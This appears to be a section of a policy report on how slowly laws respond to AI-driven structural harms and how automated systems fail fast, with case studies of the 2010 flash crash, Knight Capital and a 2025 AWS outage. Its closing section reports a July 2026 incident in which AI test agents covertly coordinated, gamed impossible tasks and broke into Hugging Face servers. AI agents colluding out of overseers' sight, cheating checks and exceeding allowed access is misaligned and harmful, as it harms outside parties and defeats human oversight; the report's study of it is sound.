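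The wait for technical standards caused much of the later delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, so companies wanted the standards before the rules took effect. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. The final vote in June 2026 was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The postponement took seven months from the Commission's proposal the previous November, while the rules themselves had taken over three years to agree. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the EU for only giving itself more time and leaving the underlying rules, which she considers excessive, largely unchanged.

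The postponed rules cover software that helps decide who receives public benefits. They will require human oversight of each system, which would help claimants in the invented country. But they don't require a government to keep enough experienced staff to do the work without the software, and the loss of those staff was the harm that became irreversible.

### How long American rules take

The best official figures on how long American safety rules take to issue are for workplace rules. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The auditors blamed extra procedural steps, changing priorities and the strict tests that courts apply. An earlier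 audit of 16 rules from four other agencies found an average of about four years.

Those timelines start only once an agency has the legal authority to act, which Congress hasn't granted for most of AI. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against sexual images made or shared without consent, including AI fakes, but no general law on AI. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (September 2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the midterms, a weak bill on electricity costs.

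The delay came despite warnings. Merve Hickok told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws and government expertise to manage AI (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). The Senate then did much of its work on AI in private meetings. By November 2026, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

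Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complains in a letter that the Senate is acting too slowly and suggests a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants enforceable rules immediately and a longer-term framework later (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

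Democrats may not have the votes to pass a strong federal AI law. Hickenlooper puts their likely maximum at 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to rule out heavy regulation, since the Trump administration prefers a light touch. Unless the two parties agree, a strong law may have to wait for a new president in January 2029, almost six years after Hickok's testimony.

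### The states

State legislatures have moved faster, though not smoothly. Governors vetoed or weakened several broad bills. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes how lawmakers came back with narrower ones on issues such as children's chatbots and AI in hiring.

Colorado shows how a broad AI law can stall. The state passed one in May 2024, postponed it, and then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was on hold in October because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the earlier version. New York's law on the safety of the most advanced models also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

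Connecticut's new law may matter more for slow harms. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have had to state in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. This could help people detect harms sooner, which no ban or fine would do. But it won't reveal when a firm stops hiring beginners, because the notices cover only mass layoffs.

### When institutions move quickly

Legislatures can act quickly. Britain's government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, even though the House had rejected the first version.

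Private institutions can act quickly too. AI had helped to double monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It controls its own website, so it needed no legislation or agreement with rivals. Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, a record at the time, Times Higher Education reported. One month is too short to judge the cap, which may have prevented a larger rise.

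The emergency laws responded to sudden events that everyone could see, such as a bank failing or hospitals filling up, so detection took almost no time and politicians feared being blamed for waiting. Governments also already knew how to provide the remedies, which were mainly money and temporary powers. A slow structural harm involves no such event. It might still get a fast response if a scandal drew attention to it, but a government in a hurry would probably address the scandal and not the underlying trend.

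### How fast is AI spreading?

A lag in laws and institutions matters less if AI changes society slowly. In the EU, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat. At that average pace, the share doubles about every 18 months, although growth slowed from 69% in the first year to 48% in the second.

Individuals have adopted AI faster. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers and the internet had spread more slowly at the same stage. But people used generative AI for only about 6% of their working hours, so the adoption rate overstates how much work had changed. AI use has surely grown since then.

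Researchers disagree about how quickly new AI abilities will change society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to take decades. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A 69-year gap would leave plenty of time for legislation, but the estimate is too unstable for governments to plan around. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2116 date is 48 years earlier than the previous survey's forecast, and that different wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

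The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued the opposite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort. If AI systems come to do most research, they could produce a century of technical progress in less than a decade. People would still need sleep, and elections and committee debates would take as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days.

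The EU would need 6.6 years to get from its proposal to its main high-risk rules. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would change as much in that time as it ordinarily does in 66 years.

This probably overstates the problem for structural harm. A discovery doesn't replace caseworkers until a government buys the resulting product, and purchasing departments wouldn't speed up tenfold either. Governments could also use AI to work faster themselves. The argument is stronger for software, which organisations can upgrade overnight once they have adopted it. If a region already relies on AI to handle its claims, the next version might take over more of the work without the region having to decide anything.

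### What a delay costs

If a harm grows at a steady rate, the number of times it doubles before a remedy arrives is the lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of 36 months, a little less than the EU took to agree the AI Act, a harm that doubles every 12 months doubles three times and becomes 8 times as large.

| Harm doubles every | Growth over 36 months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
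| 36 months | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 64 times | 16 times |

Shortening the delay by a year therefore reduces the final harm by about a fifth in the slowest case and by three quarters in the fastest, so a delay that is tolerable for one harm can be disastrous for another.

But the share of claims affected can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. If 5% of benefit claims in the invented country get no proper human review by the time somebody raises the alarm, six doublings would bring the share to 320%. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as fewer unaffected cases remain. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the *ratio* of affected to unaffected claims doubles at a steady rate, not the share. Starting at 5 to 95, six doublings give 320 to 95, which means 77% of claims are affected.

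| Ratio doubles every | Share after 36 months, starting at 5% | Share after 36 months, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 10% | 57% |
| 12 months | 30% | 84% |
| 6 months | 77% | 98% |

In the fastest case, the harm grows 15-fold instead of 64-fold if it starts at 5%, and about 2.4-fold if it starts at 40%. Extending an early exponential trend for several years therefore overstates how much a harm will grow during a delay, most of all when the harm is already common.

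Saturation also means that acting faster prevents less further spread once a harm is already common. In the fastest case, if 5% of claims are affected at the start, 46% are affected after 24 months and 77% after 36. If 40% are affected at the start, those shares are 91% and 98%, so a law that arrives after 24 months instead of 36 prevents little further spread. The earlier law still spares claimants a year of bad decisions, because a harm that has stopped spreading keeps hurting people. A harm can also get worse after it has reached everyone, for instance as the last experienced staff retire.

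### Is it better to start early or finish quickly?

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, uses curves of this shape to compare two ways of closing the gap. The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model has one S-curve for the spread of AI and another for the coverage of the law. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while AI is ahead. Kim based the legal curve on the EU AI Act. In the model, the law starts to have an effect 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release, when the Act entered into force, and then takes two years to roll out.

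In Kim's model, starting the rollout a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2%, while shortening it from two years to one cut the burden by only 30.3%. Kim concludes that timing matters about twice as much as "enforcement efficiency" and recommends that governments issue provisional guidelines early instead of waiting for a perfect law. But efficiency here means only the speed of the rollout. The model doesn't include inspectors or fines, so it can't show whether an early law is better than a strongly enforced one.

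The two-to-one result follows almost entirely from one formula. Kim places the midpoint of the law's curve at

*start + rollout ÷ 2.*

Starting a year earlier moves the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it forward by six months. The simulation's results mostly follow from this assumption. Using the same equations, we calculate that starting six months earlier would cut the burden by about 33%, nearly the same as shortening the rollout by a year.

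The result also depends on the length of the rollout. The last of the AI Act's rules will now apply four years after it entered into force. If we model a four-year rollout instead of a two-year one, the burden rises by about two thirds. Starting a year earlier then cuts the burden by 38% and halving the rollout cuts it by 40%, so starting earlier no longer reduces the burden more than a faster rollout does.

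The curve for AI is even more doubtful. Kim assumes that AI's effect on society grows as fast as the computing power used for training, which doubles every six months, and calls this a maximum-pressure scenario. On that curve, AI's spread was 94% complete by November 2025, but only 20% of European businesses used AI that year.

Kim acknowledges that the figures illustrate a tendency and are not predictions. The tendency is believable, since a law can't help anyone before it exists. But the model leaves out Collingridge's dilemma by treating early and late laws as equally good. The EU ran into that dilemma even though it started work on its AI law before ChatGPT was released.

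### Three ways to shorten the lag

**Sunset clauses** make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They can speed up agreement because opponents have less to fear from a mistake that will end by itself. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 with the same kind of time limit, which would have overridden state regulation for three years.

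An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. During a budget dispute in autumn 2025, Congress let a 2015 law expire for six weeks. That law, which the June draft would have extended, protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. For a slow harm, an expiry date also gives opponents of a remedy a chance to block it every few years, perhaps when the victims have less leverage than before.

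An **automatic trigger** starts a response agreed in advance when a measurement reaches a set level. The invented country could have passed a law that froze redundancies and restarted training as soon as successful appeals fell below a certain level. Its response would then have taken seven years instead of ten, because the three years of inquiry and legislation would have happened before the harm appeared.

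Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for AI policy, such as the point at which AI systems automate more than half of AI research. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. On jobs, they think governments can wait to respond until the labour market shows an effect. Waiting is reasonable if workers keep their leverage, but riskier if they are losing it by then.

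The hard part is choosing the measurement. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment among insured workers reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer higher than in the previous two years, and the extra benefits were about to end while millions of people still needed them. In December 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. The law itself contained a shifting baseline, so a trigger for slow harm should use a fixed one, such as the appeal success rate before automation. Someone independent should measure it, because a region that wants to avoid the freeze could discourage appeals that are likely to succeed.

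**Delegated powers** let an agency change the details of a law without going back to the legislature. The European Commission can add new uses of AI to the high-risk list, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without each country having to ratify the change, and they have done so repeatedly.

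Courts may not accept broad use of such powers. American law lets OSHA issue an emergency standard for six months without the usual procedure if workers face grave danger. In November 2021 OSHA used this power to require about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid or tested regularly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later, holding that Congress had not given the agency authority over public health in general. An agency that regulated AI under an old law would run the same risk, so legislators would again have to pass a law, this time to grant the power explicitly.

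Speed can also do harm if it means fewer people deliberate. Sahoo would keep some important decisions slow and in human hands so that governments stay practiced at making them. Sahoo would also give institutions that work on prevention a constitutionally protected budget, so that the money couldn't be diverted to the latest crisis. This would waste money in some years, but it would pay people to prepare triggers and draft laws before anyone needed them.

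## How do automated systems fail before people can react?

Some structural harms happen within minutes or hours, too fast for an election or a new law to stop them. Suppose the invented country's claims software suspends payments to anyone its fraud software flags, and the fraud software flags anyone who shares an address or a bank account with a suspended claimant. One evening a typing error suspends one person. With both programs working exactly as their buyers ordered, the suspensions spread to that person's flatmates, then to the relatives who share accounts with the flatmates, and by morning thousands of people have no money.

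Automated systems can fail in a cascade, in which each breakdown triggers the next. As with a slow harm, people can correct a cascade only if they respond before the window for correction closes, but both the response time and the window are measured in minutes.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

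Perrow blamed the design of the plant more than the operators. He thought two properties made it dangerous, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, which produce events that people can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. The table shows where Perrow placed some familiar examples.

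| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow concluded that systems that can fail quickly and are hard to understand will sooner or later have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Operators of a nuclear plant, for example, may face a fault they don't understand and have no time to work it out. A dam can also fail quickly, but engineers know what a crack in it means. Universities are hard to understand, but a mistake in one department can usually wait.

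He also doubted that better management would help. People need freedom to investigate a puzzling fault, but in a tightly coupled system they must also follow strict procedures immediately, and an organisation can't easily demand both. Backup equipment may not help either, because it adds parts that can interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

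### Can good organisations prevent them?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied several, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Staff worry constantly about failure, know their equipment thoroughly and let the person closest to a problem make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

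The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his fair summary of the optimists' view that a well-run organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it. But the records Sagan found mostly supported Perrow. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. A driver raced towards the runway and signalled them to stop.

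We could also read this story as evidence that the safeguards worked, since the fighters never took off. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make this point about Sagan's near misses in general in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), and complain that the debate offers no way to settle which reading is right.

Perrow's loosely defined categories are part of the problem. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as much less complex and tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that "normal" never meant frequent, but then no number of safe years would be evidence against his theory. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. If so,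 the theory is almost certain to fit the cases he used to build it.

The optimists' examples are no better tests. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these systems are safe because they are loosely coupled, which, if anything, supports Perrow. The sailor's authority works for a similar reason. A plane that doesn't land can fly round again, so the sailor can act without understanding what has gone wrong.

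Leveson and colleagues would keep Perrow's two properties but drop his claim that accidents are inevitable. Engineers choose how tightly to connect the parts of a system, and they can often loosen a connection at some loss of efficiency. This version of the theory seems the most useful because it lets us ask how fast a fault spreads in a particular system and how long people need to understand the fault.

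### Three failures compared

The table does this for three failures with good primary records. All three involved programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents, which might fail in other ways.

| Failure | Time to damage | Time to diagnosis | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market, May 2010 | 13 minutes | 147 days (official report) | Most prices within the hour, some investors never |
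| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 45 minutes | 14 months (official findings) | Market yes, company no |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Immediate | 50 minutes (company's engineers) | Most services in 15 hours, the last in 28 |

Official investigators have to prove their findings, so they take longer than an engineer who needs only a working diagnosis to start a repair. These three cases were also picked for study because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such systems fail.

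### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

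High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They seldom hold much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 1,800. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new buyer had appeared.

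The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

By then the fall had spread to other markets, because some traders who bought cheap E-minis were selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

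No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Just before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further.

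The importance of the one large seller is less certain. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The program also sold its last 40,000 contracts while prices were recovering, so the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator's board, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Five years later, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

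Twelve days after the crash, the regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but were still working on six main hypotheses and findings, Compliance Week reported. Trades took microseconds, but the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes data that investigators couldn't gather automatically or in a standard form. The regulators' final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, nearly five months after a fall that lasted minutes.

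Prices could recover without an explanation because the companies behind the shares hadn't changed, so buyers had a good reason to return. Some investors still lost money. Exchanges cancelled only the trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier ones, so somebody who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million because it failed to install new code on one server.

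In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician forgot one of them. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out many smaller ones. It used a counter to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code and hadn't retested the function.

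After the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg. The server then kept sending orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the server. Trading continued because this feedback was missing, whereas the flash crash involved feedback that made selling speed up. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

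Senior employees at Knight noticed a problem at the opening, when they saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the servers, so exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too. This is close to what Perrow would predict, since people who don't understand a fault can easily make it worse. Like calling off a landing, disconnecting from the market would have required no diagnosis. But the technicians had no clear guidance on when to do it, and Knight had no procedure for halting the servers automatically. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

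People also had a chance to prevent the loss. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also found that a simple check by a second technician could have caught the missed server. Knight's failure was therefore closer to an ordinary accident than to a structural harm, although the speed of the market made a small mistake ruinous.

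The stock market kept working, but Knight did not recover. It needed a $400 million rescue within days, and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. That October, the SEC published its findings, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule meant to prevent such errors.

### The Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to its DynamoDB database in northern Virginia. Many other services depended on DynamoDB, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

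A program that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS had one program that regularly wrote new plans for these addresses. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, each running independently in case another failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two of the copies, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

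1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile B applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. A finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over B's newer one.
4. B deleted A's plan because it was so old. That plan was now in use, so the directory entry for DynamoDB became empty.

Each step made sense on its own, but the timing caused a failure. The failure also supports Perrow's warning about backups, because AWS ran several copies to make the system more reliable. The deletion left the system in a state where no copy could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

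New connections to DynamoDB failed as soon as the entry became empty, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to the directory in 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 a.m. They were much quicker than the flash crash investigators, probably in part because one company ran all the relevant systems and had all the records.

But the outage continued for almost 12 more hours after engineers had fixed its original cause. AWS keeps track of its physical servers through short-term agreements called leases, and many of these had expired during the night. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished. The system then queued them again and stopped making progress.

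A simplified example shows how a busy system can get stuck like this. Suppose a system handles 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after 4 minutes. If 1,000 arrive together, it completes 400 and the other 600 expire. The senders try again, but the 600 expired requests ahead of theirs take 6 minutes to clear, so the new requests expire too. The system keeps working at full speed but never completes another request. If somebody empties the queue and admits no more than 400 requests at a time, the system can finish the remaining 600 in 6 minutes.

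AWS engineers did something similar, though they had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited new work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which emptied the machines' queues. By 5:28 the leases were back. Fixing the original cause had not been enough, so this was hysteresis on a scale of hours.

The delays then started another loop. AWS brought new servers into service before their network connections were ready, so they failed automatic health checks. The checking system removed them, returned them when they passed, and removed them again. This extra work slowed the checks, so AWS's automatic safeguards removed more capacity, including working servers. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

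AWS declared the event over at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began, and restored the last damaged database clusters early the next morning. The technical recovery was complete or nearly so, but customers had still lost a working day. An outage in the same region four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so repairing one fault doesn't prevent later ones.

After the outage, AWS switched off the faulty programs worldwide until it could correct them. It could do this because it could run DynamoDB without them for a while. The invented country could not switch off its claims software so easily in year 13, because it would have no experienced caseworkers left to decide the claims.

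## Could large populations of AI agents cause fast failures, and can safeguards contain them?

AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, such as booking a trip or finding a software flaw, unlike the programs behind the flash crash, Knight Capital's losses and the Amazon outage. Companies now run thousands of agents at once. Whether a fault among them spreads or dies out depends mostly on *R*, the average number of further failures each failure causes.

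If R is 0.5, one failure leads on average to half a failure, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 including the first. For any R below 1, the average total is

*1 ÷ (1 − R).*

An R of 0.9 therefore gives an average total of 10. Once R reaches 1, that average has no limit, and a single fault may spread widely.

### Why agents might fail together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which is cooperation that others don't want. Their seven risk factors include "emergent agency", in which a group of agents has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone, and network effects. Agents may strengthen network effects because they can use e-mail, websites and other software much as people do. This lets agents link systems that no engineer connected, which gives a fault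 more ways to spread.

Many agents are also copies of the same few models, so they may all make the same mistake at the same moment, even if no fault spreads between them. Using different models helps less than we might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

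An agent built on a language model can take seconds to decide, so it is much slower than the trading programs of 2010. But competition may reward speed. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. A business that paused to let a person check its offers would have lost most of its sales.

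Groups of agents can also develop habits that nobody designed. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had 24 agents play a game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, won points if its partner chose the same one, and remembered only its last five rounds. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a larger group, yet the whole group soon settled on one letter. Some groups strongly favoured particular letters even when an agent tested alone showed no preference. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss how they behave together. Agreeing on a letter is harmless, though, and neither experiment shows how often real agents would cause a cascade.

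### What central banks fear

Financial regulators worry about agents that all react in the same way. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also said agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Two days later the European Central Bank published research on the few companies that supply AI to financial firms. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes how firms can share a risk through their supplier even if they use its AI for different tasks.

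In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, signalled that AI agents may need their own rules, as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to supervise everything an agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has added that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

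Regulators have little data to test these warnings. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, said that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks. It named market correlations among the hardest risks to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The Bank of England has turned to simulations, focusing on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

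One experiment suggests that AI traders might herd less than people do. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve (2025) gave language models a trading game that finance professionals had played years earlier. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier traders' decisions. Prices adjusted so that copying the crowd was a mistake. The models made the rational choice 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But when Hansen and Lee changed the game so that herding was profitable and told the models to maximise profit, the models could herd too. The traders also had separate hints, whereas Barr worries that traders may all rely on the same information.

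### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026). The table combines these findings with the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

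| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up their main message board, and more than 50 join within hours |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it was attacked |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |

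The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and the attack lasted about two. Nobody knows exactly what ended most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut down many of the agents on 12 July, including all 11 of the most important coordinators, but they couldn't establish why. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

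People had time to intervene, because the message board ran for more than two days before the attack began, whereas Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes. But OpenAI didn't understand what it was seeing. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and on 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the messages or what they meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and resumed the tests. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

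The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves without instructions from people. They divided up the work, and some assigned tasks to others. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, which helps explain this behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, which may be why they understood one another's very short messages.

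Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and they quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool a check that they expected in the scoring, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company for no gain because this false belief had spread among them.

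The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they often got in one another's way. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The intrusion was serious, but Hugging Face ended the part that involved its systems by cutting off access. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards it uses for public products, and concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that those safeguards would have detected the activity.

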